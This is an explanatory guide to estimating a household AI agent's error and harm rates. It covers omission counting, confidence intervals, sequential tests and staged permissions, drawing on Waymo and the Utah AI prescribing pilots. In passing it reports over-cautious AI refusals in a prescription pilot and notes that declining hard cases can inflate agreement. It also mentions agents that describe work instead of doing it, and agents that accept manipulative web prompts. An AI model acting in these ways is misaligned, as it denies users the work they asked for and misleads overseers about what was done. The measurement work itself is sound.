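Two AI systems are especially likely to share blind spots if they rely on the same source. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes from different companies listened to the same medical interpreter, who left out nine things. One scribe's notes repeated six of these omissions and the other's repeated seven, so at least four were missing from both. Different models may also share blind spots. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the type of error that GPT-5.5 found least often was also the hardest for Claude Opus 4.7.

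Other mistakes push the estimate up. In ecology, errors in reading DNA samples can create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which makes the population look larger than it is. The same thing happens in a household if the partner writes "forgot the school thing", the model writes "no reply to Mrs Patel, 4 March", and nobody realises that these are the same omission. If the user overlooks two of the six matches, the estimate rises from 20 to 30 (12 × 10 / 4). Each entry should therefore include the date and sender of the message. The estimate will also be too high if the partner checks only the inbox and the model checks only the bank account, because their lists will barely overlap.

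An estimator called Chao1 works with repeated sightings instead of two lists. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent had to work out how many documents a source contained, and at first simply assumed about 100. It later drew 450 documents at random and saw 391 different ones, 336 of them once and 51 of them twice. Chao1 gives

391 + 336² / (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498

which was the true number. Chao1 works well here because the draws were random, whereas people looking for omissions tend to find the obvious ones first. Still, if a household has several checkers and almost every omission is on only one list, there are probably many more to find.

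### Reconciling the record later

Many omissions eventually show up in records that other people keep. A bank statement shows a late fee, or a cousin asks why nobody replied about the wedding. In delayed reconciliation, the user waits a month or more, then compares these records with the agent's log.

The user lists what should have happened that month, using bank statements, renewal notices and the calendar. If an item has no entry in the log, the user checks whether the agent had the information and permission it needed to act. The list also gives the total needed to calculate a miss rate. If 25 bills fell due in October and the agent missed two, the miss rate is 8%. The user can do the same for months before they had the agent, to count what they missed themselves.

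Some omissions leave clues in later messages. ACEDS suggests that lawyers search for phrases such as "per my earlier memo" to find documents that were mentioned but never handed over. Similarly, the user could search their inbox for "second notice", "just following up" or "did you get my message", which suggest that someone expected an answer and didn't get one.

Reading what the agent sends also helps. In Wu's study, the user found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or never came. The system had 4,286 automated tests at the time. The study left out failures that the tests caught, so it understates their value, and Wu may be an unusually attentive user. Even so, reading the output for half an hour a week continued to find more than the automatic checks did.

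When a search finds nothing, the search may have failed. Wu spent weeks investigating a failed backup with diagnostic tools that the operating system was blocking. The tools returned empty results, which looked the same as finding no problem. Before trusting an empty result, the user should check that the search can find something they know is there.

Reconciliation misses omissions that nobody else records or complains about, such as a missed price cut or a missed invitation from a friend too polite to ask again. As with pending tasks, the user should wait equally long after each month before comparing months. Even a long wait may not be enough, because Wu's 60-day backup failure was only the longest found by the end of the study, and longer ones may have gone undiscovered.

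### When the recorded error rate rises

A user who adopts any of these methods will probably see the agent's recorded error rate go up. *Four Lessons From Three Months Inside An Agentic Harness* (Tunguz, 2026) describes an extreme case involving r2, an agent that works through tasks in a Gmail inbox. Its recorded error rate was zero for six weeks, then rose to 15% and later to 34%. Tunguz attributes the rise to a change in the system that made failures visible, not to the agent getting worse. Before the change, 21 email threads had been stuck in an error state, the oldest for 18 days. Now failures appear immediately, and the system retries a failed task four times and sets it aside if it still fails.

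Tunguz doesn't say what the 34% is a share of. Suppose r2 handles 100 threads, of which 90 succeed on the first attempt and ten fail on the first attempt and all four retries. Then 10% of threads fail, but 36% of attempts do (50 out of 140). If Tunguz was counting attempts, the retries alone could account for much of the rise.

The 34% also seems to cover only failures the system can detect, such as an expired login. Tunguz says it still takes a human to notice when the model describes the work instead of doing it. The rate could therefore leave out many silent omissions.

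The recorded error rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of errors detected. If r2's true rate was 34% all along and the system now detects every error, then the share detected rose from 0% to 44% and then to 100%. The recorded rate can rise while the agent improves. Suppose an agent gets 20% of tasks wrong and the user detects a tenth of the errors, so the recorded rate is 2%. A year later, the agent gets 10% wrong and the user detects nine-tenths of the errors, so the recorded rate is 9%.

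Tunguz's account is strong evidence that the original zero was wrong, but much weaker evidence that r2's performance stayed the same. The system was changing throughout, and it has reversed 65 of its own faulty updates. Some of the new errors may have occurred because r2 had actually got worse.

To tell better detection from worse performance, the user should record each error under the date when the agent should have acted, even if it was noticed later. Tunguz's 21 stuck threads would then count against the weeks in which they failed, which would no longer show zero errors. The user can also apply a new check to old messages. If a discard sample finds a 1% elusion rate in November, a sample from September's archive will show whether September was any better. If the old messages are gone, the user should log the date the new check began and not compare error rates from before and after it.

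## Estimating error rates and rare harms from few tasks

Once the user has added the silent omissions, the log might show 12 errors in 40 days at ten tasks a day, or 3% of 400 tasks. That rate describes only those 40 days. The user mostly wants to know how often the agent will fail from now on, and an agent with a long-run error rate of 2% or 4% could easily have made 12 errors too.

### Turning a count into a range

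A confidence interval gives the range of error rates that fit the count reasonably well. The exact binomial interval finds each end separately. For 12 errors in 400 tasks, the lower end is the error rate at which the agent would have only a 2.5% chance of making 12 or more errors. The upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of making 12 or fewer. A spreadsheet can find both with its inverse beta function, where x is the number of errors and n the number of tasks:

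lower = BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1)

upper = BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x)

The interval here runs from 1.6% to 5.2%. If the tasks are independent and the agent doesn't change, intervals made this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The same 5% error rate means very different things after 40 tasks and after 4,000:

| Errors | Tasks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
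| 20 | 400 | 5% | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 5% | 4.3% to 5.7% |

The simpler formula in many textbooks, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work well with so few errors. For two errors in 40 tasks, it gives 5% ± 6.8%, which includes negative error rates. For no errors, it gives 0% ± 0%.

When errors are uncommon, the precision of the estimated error rate depends mostly on how many errors the log contains. Estimating a low rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 errors. At a 3% error rate, that means about 3,200 tasks, or most of a year at ten tasks a day. Comparing two rates takes even more tasks.

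### Checking only some of the tasks

Few users will check all 400 tasks. If the user checks a random 100 and finds three errors, the estimate is still 3%, but the interval is now 0.6% to 8.5%. For predicting next month's errors, only the number of checks matters, so checking 100 of 400 tasks is about as informative as checking 100 of 4,000.

The sampling fraction matters if the user wants to know how many errors those particular 400 tasks contain, perhaps to find and fix them. If the user has checked 100 tasks, only the other 300 are uncertain, so the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − 100/400) = 0.87. The fraction also determines the chance of finding a rare event. If the agent did serious damage on five of the 400 tasks and the user checks a random tenth of the tasks, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of the five.

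The user can also check a larger share of the risky tasks and estimate errors for each group separately, as with the archived messages, but one error in a lightly checked group can change the estimated total a lot. Say the agent made 60 payments and did 340 other tasks. The user checks every payment and finds two errors, then checks a random 34 of the other tasks and finds one. Because the user checked a tenth of the other tasks, that one error counts as ten, and the estimated total is 12. The estimate would have been two if the user had found no errors among the 34, and 22 if they had found two.

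### What a clean record allows

Serious harms are rare, so most logs will contain none. If the agent causes harm with probability p on each task, the chance of getting through n tasks without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible p is the one that gives a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

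p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 400 tasks without harm, the rate could still be as high as 3/400 = 0.75%. At ten tasks a day, that is one harm every 13 days, so 40 clean days can't rule out an agent that does damage about once a fortnight. (The two-sided interval above leaves only 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after a clean record is higher, at about 3.7/n.)

Showing that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks without harm, or 300 days at ten tasks a day. If one harm occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 tasks. Even a good agent can easily fail this test. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without harm. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 13,000.

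Harms that the user doesn't notice make the agent's record look cleaner than it is. If the user would notice only half of all harms, 400 tasks with no noticed harm give only as much evidence as 200 fully checked tasks, and the upper limit on the harm rate doubles to 1.5%.

### How far driverless cars have to drive

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within a fifth would require data on about 96 deaths, which at that rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

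Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now covered almost exactly the first distance. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports on the company's analysis of 271 million driverless miles. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. With 185 crashes, chance alone would shift the rate by only about 15% either way.

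At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would be barely enough to show that self-driving cars are no worse. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that, like Waymo's own analysis, favours its cars. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. A fifth of the distance was therefore plenty for comparing crash rates, though less than one death would be expected over that distance.

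A personal agent that handles ten tasks a day handles 3,650 a year. If none of them causes harm, the rate of harm is probably below about 1 in 1,200 tasks. Studying much rarer harms requires pooling records from many users.

### When one loss outweighs the rest

Average severity is a poor summary when a few losses are far larger than the others. Pan and colleagues expect this to be common among agents, where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

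If an agent makes a $10 error on 11 of every 400 tasks and a $2,000 error on one of every 1,000, its errors cost an average of $2.28 per task, of which 28 cents comes from the small errors and $2 from the large ones. But a user who logs 400 tasks has a 67% chance of seeing no large error, and will then estimate the cost at about 28 cents per task. A user who sees one large error will estimate it at about $5.28, so an average over 400 tasks will almost never be close to the true figure.

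A separate count for each level of harm avoids this, and the user can add an upper limit on the rate of any level that hasn't occurred. After 400 tasks, the entry for irreversible losses might read "none so far, rate below 0.75%". If such a loss would cost $2,000, these losses alone could cost up to $15 per task on average. A payment card with a $200 limit would cut that to $1.50 immediately, while any realistic amount of logging would lower it only slowly.

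Near misses can add information because they are more common than harms. A near miss is an error that would have caused harm if someone or something hadn't stopped it, such as a wrong account number that the user spots before approving a payment. If the agent prepares eight wrong payments in 400 tasks (2%) and the user overlooks one wrong payment in ten, about 0.2% of tasks should end in a harmful payment, even if none has so far.

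The weak point is the "one in ten". The user could estimate it by having someone plant 20 wrong payments among the approval requests and make sure none can go through. If the user overlooked two of the 20, the interval for the share overlooked would be 1% to 32%. The rate of harmful payments would then be between about 0.02% and 0.6%, before allowing for uncertainty about the eight.

Near misses are also little help in estimating the risk of harms with a different cause. An agent that never prepares a wrong payment might still delete the family photographs, and there may be no smaller deletions beforehand as a warning. Similarly, the California road-test records that Pan and colleagues analyse list 479 occasions on which a test car left autonomous mode, but nobody can use them to estimate the number of crashes without knowing how many would have ended in one.

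### Tasks that fail together

All the intervals so far assume that tasks are independent, which they rarely are. An expired login can cause every task the agent attempts that day to fail, and ten such errors give the user little more information than one.

Statisticians measure this with the within-day correlation, ρ. It is 0 if an error on one task reveals nothing about the day's other tasks, and 1 if all of a day's tasks succeed or fail together. Each task has variance p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. In a day with m tasks, there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tasks, and each pair adds ρp(1 − p). The variance of the day's error count is therefore

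m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. With ten tasks a day and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 400 tasks provide about as much information as 400/1.9 ≈ 210 independent ones. The interval for 12 errors widens from 1.6%–5.2% to about 1.1%–6.3%, and the upper limit after a clean record rises from 0.75% to about 1.4%. By the same rough conversion, bounding the rate at 1 in 1,000 takes 570 clean days instead of 300.

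Adding days improves the estimate more than adding tasks per day. Twenty tasks a day for 40 days would give about as much information as 276 independent tasks, but ten a day for 80 days would give about as much as 421.

It is hard to estimate ρ from a dozen errors. It is easier to compare the variance of the weekly error counts with their average. If errors are independent and the error rate and workload are steady, the variance divided by the average should be close to 1. If the counts for six equally busy weeks are 1, 0, 7, 2, 0 and 8, the average is 3 and the variance is 12.8, so the ratio is 4.3 and the interval should be about √4.3 ≈ 2.1 times as wide. Six weeks give only a rough ratio, but one this large is a good reason to look for a shared cause.

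Ignoring this extra scatter can make chance variation look like a trend. In Pan and colleagues' analysis of the road tests, the rate at which Waymo's cars left autonomous mode seemed to fall by about 2% a month between 2017 and 2019. Assuming independent events, the standard error was 1.1 percentage points, so the decline would be weak evidence of improvement. But Waymo's monthly counts had a variance-to-mean ratio of 2.03 after allowing for mileage and trend. Correcting for that raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the correction.

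Errors can also be dependent for longer than a day, such as when the agent saves an old address. Grouping errors by day then understates the dependence. The shared-cause labels in the log help reveal these longer runs of errors.

Collecting more measurements within each period doesn't make up for having few periods. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes an experiment on how lack of sleep affected one person's blood sugar. The monitor took about 103 readings a day, but the experiment had only eight treatment periods. The first analysis found a small effect (p = 0.023), which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers revised their model (p = 0.66).

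### After an update

The agent becomes partly a new system when it gets a new model, prompt or permission, or when it adds anything to its memory. The user then has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

The strictest approach is to restart the count whenever the agent changes, which avoids mixing results from two systems. But if the agent changes once a month, the user never has more than about 300 tasks on one version, and even a perfect record over those tasks can't bring the limit below 1%. If the agent rewrites its own notes every night, the count never covers more than one day's tasks.

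Down-weighting keeps the old tasks but counts each as less than one. With a weight of one half, 300 clean tasks on the old version and 100 on the new one count as 250, which gives a limit of 1.2%. At 300 tasks a month, if the weight halves again with every monthly update, the total can never exceed 600, so the limit never falls below 0.5%. However, the weight is a guess. If the update broke bill payments, a long record of successful payments will hide the damage for weeks.

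Rerunning a fixed set of private tasks requires no such guess. The user keeps perhaps 50 errands with known correct results and gives them to the agent after each update, using a test calendar and unsent drafts. If the new version fails five tasks that the old one passed, and passes none that the old one failed, the update has probably made things worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would be failures only about 3% of the time. The tasks have to stay private so that no developer trains a model on them. The user should also clear them from the agent's memory, or it may repeat its earlier answers.

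If a new fault affects 5% of tasks, a set of 50 tasks has a 92% chance of producing at least one failure. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 39%. The user can improve these odds by choosing difficult tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on conditions where failure is more likely, such as reworded requests, tools that time out and web content with malicious instructions. The pass rate on these tasks can't be used to estimate the everyday error rate, but it can show that something has changed.

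For most households, it is probably best to rerun the private tasks after every update the user knows about and keep a separate count for each version. Memory changes too often for this, so the user can note large changes in the log and continue the same count. A new permission requires a new count only for the tasks it affects. For example, if an agent that has handled 200 emails well gains permission to make payments, the user can keep the email count but needs a new one for payments, because the emails are no evidence of how the agent handles them.

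### Looking at the results every day

Many users will watch the log and give the agent more freedom once it has done well for a while. This is risky because even an unreliable agent will eventually get many tasks right in a row. An agent that gets 10% of its tasks wrong has a 12% chance of getting the next 20 right. But a user who waits for a run of 20 correct tasks has a more than 99% chance of seeing one within 400 tasks.

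Ordinary significance tests have the same weakness. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the user runs it after each of ten equal batches of tasks. The user could avoid this by choosing the analysis date beforehand and looking only once, but few people could ignore their agent's mistakes for three months, and doing so would be unwise.

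A sequential test lets the user check the results after every task. The user chooses an error rate that would be unacceptable, say 10%, and one that would be good, say 2%. The score starts at 1. After each correct task, the user multiplies it by 0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.089, because a correct result is slightly more likely at a 2% error rate than at 10%. After each error, the user multiplies it by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. If the score ever reaches 20, the user can conclude that the error rate is below 10%.

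The test works because the score is a fair bet against the bad agent. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1

so the score doesn't grow on average. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of wrongly trusting the agent is therefore at most 5%, however often the user looks. If the true rate is worse than 10%, the chance is lower still.

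An agent with no errors passes after 36 tasks. That is seven more than a fixed-length test would need, because this test allows looking at the results at any time. Each error adds about 20 tasks, including the failed one, so an agent with one error passes after 56.

To calculate an anytime-valid interval, the user places a similar bet against every possible error rate, instead of just one unacceptable rate, and keeps the rates whose score has not yet reached 20. The interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every moment the user might look, but it is wider than an ordinary interval. For 12 errors in 400 tasks, a simple version that spreads the bets evenly gives 0.8% to 7.3%, compared with 1.6% to 5.2% for the ordinary interval. After 400 tasks without an error, its upper limit is 2.2%. Daza points to work by Malenica and colleagues that applies such methods to n-of-1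 trials.

Neither method solves the problem of tasks that fail together. The bet is fair only if the bad agent has at least a 10% chance of error on each task, whatever happened on the previous ones. If errors cluster on certain days, the agent can pass the test during a long period without errors. Scoring whole days instead of tasks is slower but safer.

### Giving permissions in stages

A user can choose a middle ground between approving everything and approving nothing. Utah's 2026 pilot of AI prescribing shows how to widen an AI system's authority in steps. An app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's appointment.

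According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), physicians approve each of the app's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a sample of cases, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app escalates. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

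Accounts differ on the details. ABC News, relying on the company's post, describes two physicians in the first stage and a monthly 10% sample in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician and a weekly sample.

Fixing the number of patients beforehand prevents the company from advancing because of a lucky streak, but 100 patients is a small sample. If each patient gets one prescription, an app that physicians would agree with only 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. An app with a true agreement rate of exactly 95% has a 38% chance of falling short.

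The requirement of no serious adverse events is also weak at first. An app that seriously harmed 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500. After 500 patients without a serious event, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of serious harm. That may be acceptable because Nolla has made serious harm unlikely in other ways. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the app can only choose from preapproved treatments, offers no oral medicines and doesn't cover severe acne.

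A first stage without harm is evidence about the app and the physicians together, because the physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. Only the agreement rate measures the app's own decisions. Similarly, if a household agent asks before every payment and no wrong payment goes out, the user may have been catching its mistakes. The decision to let the agent pay alone should therefore depend on how many of its proposed payments were wrong.

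The measured agreement rate depends on who checks and how. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives early results from a different pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. The company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Because the second review covered only disagreements, it could only raise the agreement rate. Either figure is defensible, but only the 97% would meet Nolla's target.

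Doctronic's system also declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and the physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. An AI system can reach a high agreement rate by declining to decide difficult cases, so a target for a household agent should also limit needless questions to the user.

In a third Utah pilot, Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass the first stage 44% of the time but the second less than 1% of the time. Wrongly passing such a system at the first stage does limited damage, because a physician still reviews the next 1,000 requests after the fact.

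A household could copy this arrangement for bills. At first the agent prepares each payment and the user approves it. With 25 bills a month, an agent that makes no errors would pass the sequential test in about six weeks. It could then pay bills of up to $200 alone, while the user checks every payment against the bank statement each week. A 10% sample would be too small, because the user would check only two or three bills a month. Sampling suits email better, since a tenth of 300 emails a month is 30 checks. Even if the user found no errors in a month, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 10%, and it would take ten such months to lower it to 1%.

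The user should also decide in advance what would lead them to revoke a permission. A small error can just lower the score in the sequential test, but after a serious harm the agent should immediately go back to asking for approval. Pan and colleagues also recommend matching the response to the risk, from extra logging to blocking the action. Writing the rules down makes them harder to relax after a good month. Nolla has less freedom to change its plan, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change.

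## Measuring how well the user does the same tasks

An agent's error rate doesn't show whether someone should use it unless we also know how often that person gets the same tasks wrong. An agent that gets 3% of tasks wrong is an improvement for someone who gets 8% wrong, but worse for someone who gets 1% wrong. Waymo's crash counts would be as hard to interpret without the rate for human drivers. The 10% limit in the sequential test is far too lenient for a user who already pays 99 bills in 100 on time.

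### Choosing what to compare

The user can work alone, let the agent work alone, or supervise it. Someone deciding whether to adopt an agent should compare working alone with supervising it, since few people let an agent handle their inbox without ever checking its work. Someone who already supervises an agent and is considering letting it pay bills unchecked should compare supervising it with letting it work alone.

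A person supervising an agent doesn't reliably do better than the better of the two would alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came with a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict how well one person will supervise one agent.

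*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested all three arrangements on web pages designed to manipulate the visitor. People gave in out of habit, while agents often put finishing the task first. One agent agreed to personalised advertising because a trick question made this look necessary. Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the traps, but it also narrowed the supervisors' attention and took mental effort. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected the agent's output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that the user would catch most of the agent's errors, so the user has to measure the error rate under supervision directly.

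*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a template for reporting such comparisons that covers the task, the kind of AI access, the effect size, the alternative and the period. An invented household example might read: "From October to December, the share of bills paid late was 4 percentage points lower (95% interval: 12 lower to 4 higher) when OpenClaw prepared each bill for approval than when the user paid bills with calendar reminders."

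According to the guidelines, many thresholds for AI capabilities don't specify whether the human baseline includes help from AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models build agents for business tasks, the people who provided the human baseline could use Claude Code. That is a reasonable choice, but a reader who assumed these people worked unaided would misread the result.

For a household, "alone" should mean with whatever the user would use if they had no agent. That may include a shared calendar, a chatbot or a partner who remembers birthdays. For regular bills it may be a direct debit, which is harder for an agent to beat than the user's memory. In *Prospective memories in the wild*, Rummel, Snijder and Kvavilashvili (2022) had 250 people list their plans for the next five days and later report which they had completed. Apart from a plan's importance, the best predictor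 of completion was whether the person had used a reminder. Plans with reminders had about 2.4 times the odds of being completed. People choose which plans get a reminder, so this isn't a clean measure of how much reminders help. Still, a baseline that bans reminders wouldn't show how the user would normally manage without an agent.

### How often people forget, ignore and mistype

Everyday plans often fall through, but mostly for reasons other than forgetting. Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026), in *Why do we forget?*, asked 102 distance-learning students each evening to list two non-routine tasks for the next day. The following evening, the students marked what they had done and gave a reason for anything they hadn't. The human "error rate" depends heavily on which reasons count:

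| What counts as a failure | Plans | Share of all 1,823 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything not done | 565 | 31% |
| Forgotten, no time, or too tired or unmotivated | 237 | 13% |
| Forgotten | 54 | 3% |

Compared with these students, an agent that left 10% of tasks undone would look far better by the top row and far worse by the bottom one. The middle row is probably the fairest comparison, because an agent could have helped with those plans but not with the 190 that students rescheduled or dropped for something else. Even that row includes plans that no software can carry out, such as getting a haircut, so a user's own baseline should cover only tasks they could give to the agent.

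Haas and colleagues found a similar pattern in another team's data, where people left 131 of 409 plans undone and blamed forgetting for 13.7% of those. Both sets of figures rely on people's own explanations, and people may find it easier to admit that they ran out of time than that they forgot.

Clerical mistakes are rarer, at least per item. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. Errors appeared in 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data, and in 0.14% when two people typed it independently and someone resolved the differences. Different rules for counting errors can change such rates by a factor of two or more.

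Even an error rate of 0.29% per field adds up over a whole form. If errors are independent, someone filling in 20 fields for an insurance quote has a 5.6% chance of making at least one mistake. In *Validation and psychometric properties of the commitment to hip protectors (C-HiP) index*, 13 volunteers typed in paper surveys with an error rate of 1.02%, yet 84% of the surveys had at least one discrepancy between their two typed versions. So a user who counts the agent's mistakes per errand can't compare that count with a human error rate per field.

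Figures for unanswered email are even less useful as error rates. Fortune (2016) reported data from the email service Boomerang, in which recipients answered 53% of messages written at a third-grade reading level and 39% of those at college level. Many of the unanswered messages presumably needed no answer. People also put off replying because they expect another recipient to answer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Why people don't reply to your emails*.

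Published rates can give a rough idea of what to expect, but they can't replace the user's own baseline. For example, *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments, takes most of its human scores from published studies. Its version of one picture-recognition task is probably easier than the original, so people would likely score higher on it than the published human score, and comparing agents with that score makes them look better than they should.

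*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people and AI systems do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. It recommends a large, representative sample of adults because its aim is to measure human ability in general. A household needs to test only one person but needs a lot of data on that person.

### Keeping a record before the agent arrives

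The most direct method is to start the log a month or two before connecting the agent. The user records each task opportunity and grades the outcome by the same one-line standards they will later apply to the agent. An evening list like the one Haas and colleagues used takes a couple of minutes. *Assessment of goal-directed behavior with the 3D videogame EPELI* includes six ready-made questions about the past 24 hours, such as whether the person forgot an appointment, did something twice or almost forgot something. The answers are ranges such as "1–2 times" and don't include the number of tasks, so they can supplement a log but can't replace it.

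Keeping the log will probably improve the user's performance, because writing "call the dentist" at night serves as a reminder and people tend to be more careful when they monitor themselves. The log also leaves out anything the user never noticed, such as a renewal notice in an unopened email. Both effects inflate the user's baseline, which makes the agent look worse by comparison than it should.

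Timing can bias the result the other way. People often look for help in a bad month, as Bhatia did while planning a wedding. Suppose a user normally misses 5% of deadlines but misses 12% in the month before the wedding. The rate would probably fall back towards 5% even without an agent, so the user would wrongly credit the agent with the improvement. Randomly assigning tasks to the user or the agent over the same weeks avoids this problem.

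A short baseline is also imprecise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators that human baselines should be validated and statistically robust. If the user made four errors in 100 tasks before adoption and the agent then made 12 in 400, the rates are 4% and 3%. The standard error of the difference is roughly

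√(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/400) = 2.1 percentage points

so the agent could be about five points better than the user or three points worse. The 100 baseline tasks contribute 84% of the variance. Another 100 tasks in the baseline would narrow the interval much more than another 100 by the agent, but the user can collect them only by delaying the agent or by looking further back.

### Auditing old mail and missed deadlines

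An audit of old records has the advantage that the user didn't know anyone would check them. The user picks a period before they started using the agent, ideally the same season a year earlier, and draws a random sample of messages they received. They mark the ones that needed an answer, then look for the answers in the sent folder. The audit can also cover late fees, lapsed renewals and appointments they had to rebook.

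The audit needs a cut-off for late replies, such as two weeks. In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015), more than 90% of replies came within a day, so a message with no reply after two weeks is unlikely to get one. The user may have phoned instead, though.

To compare the user with the agent, both measurements have to end at the same point, in this case whether the sender got a reply. Suppose 40 of 300 sampled messages needed an answer and six never got one. The user's failure rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 30%. The agent that surfaced 270 of the 300 messages that mattered missed only 10%, but the user still had to answer the ones it surfaced. If the user answers 95% of those, then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the messages that mattered get an answer and 14.5% don't, which is almost the same as the user's 15%.

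Old records are also hard to read accurately. Garza and colleagues found an error rate of 6.57% when people extracted data from medical records, over 20 times the rate for typing. They cite studies from other fields in which human inspectors had error rates of 16% to 30%. A user who overlooks a fifth of their old failures will record a true failure rate of 15% as 12%. The user may also excuse their own late reply because they remember how busy they were, but not make the same allowance for the agent. Someone else could grade both sets of outcomes without knowing who produced them. An audit can't recover messages the user deleted or promises they made over the phone.

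### Doing the same task twice

In duplicate work, the user and the agent do the same task separately, and neither sees the other's result until both have finished. This works for tasks such as shortlisting hotels, summarising a week's email or filling in a form without submitting it, but not for paying a bill or cancelling a subscription, because only one of them can actually do it.

Duplicate work compares the user and the agent on tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose they both do 60 tasks:

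| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 50 | 2 |
| **User wrong** | 6 | 2 |

The user's error rate is 8/60, or 13%, and the agent's is 4/60, or 7%. Only the eight tasks that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better, and the agent got six of those right. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so 60 tasks are too few to tell which is better.

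The grader should check the tasks where the user's and the agent's results differ, plus a random sample of those where they match. Checking only the differences, as the supervisor of the 13 survey volunteers did, works well for finding typing errors but would miss any task where the user and the agent made the same mistake, for instance because both trusted an out-of-date web page.

People may take more care than usual when they are being compared with their agent. The agent's job may also be easier than usual. If it only prepares a form, it can't fail when submitting it, which is where the television refund went wrong. In *CogArena*, the agents had no deadlines, so they could never time out as a person could. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state the number of people in a human baseline and any differences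 between their test and the AI's. A household can record both in two lines of the log.

### What delegation does to the baseline

After a year of delegating tasks to the agent, the user may have become worse at doing them. They may have stopped looking at the calendar, forgotten how the insurer's website works or lost track of which bills are due. Research doesn't yet show how large this effect is. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't establish how working with AI affects skill retention.

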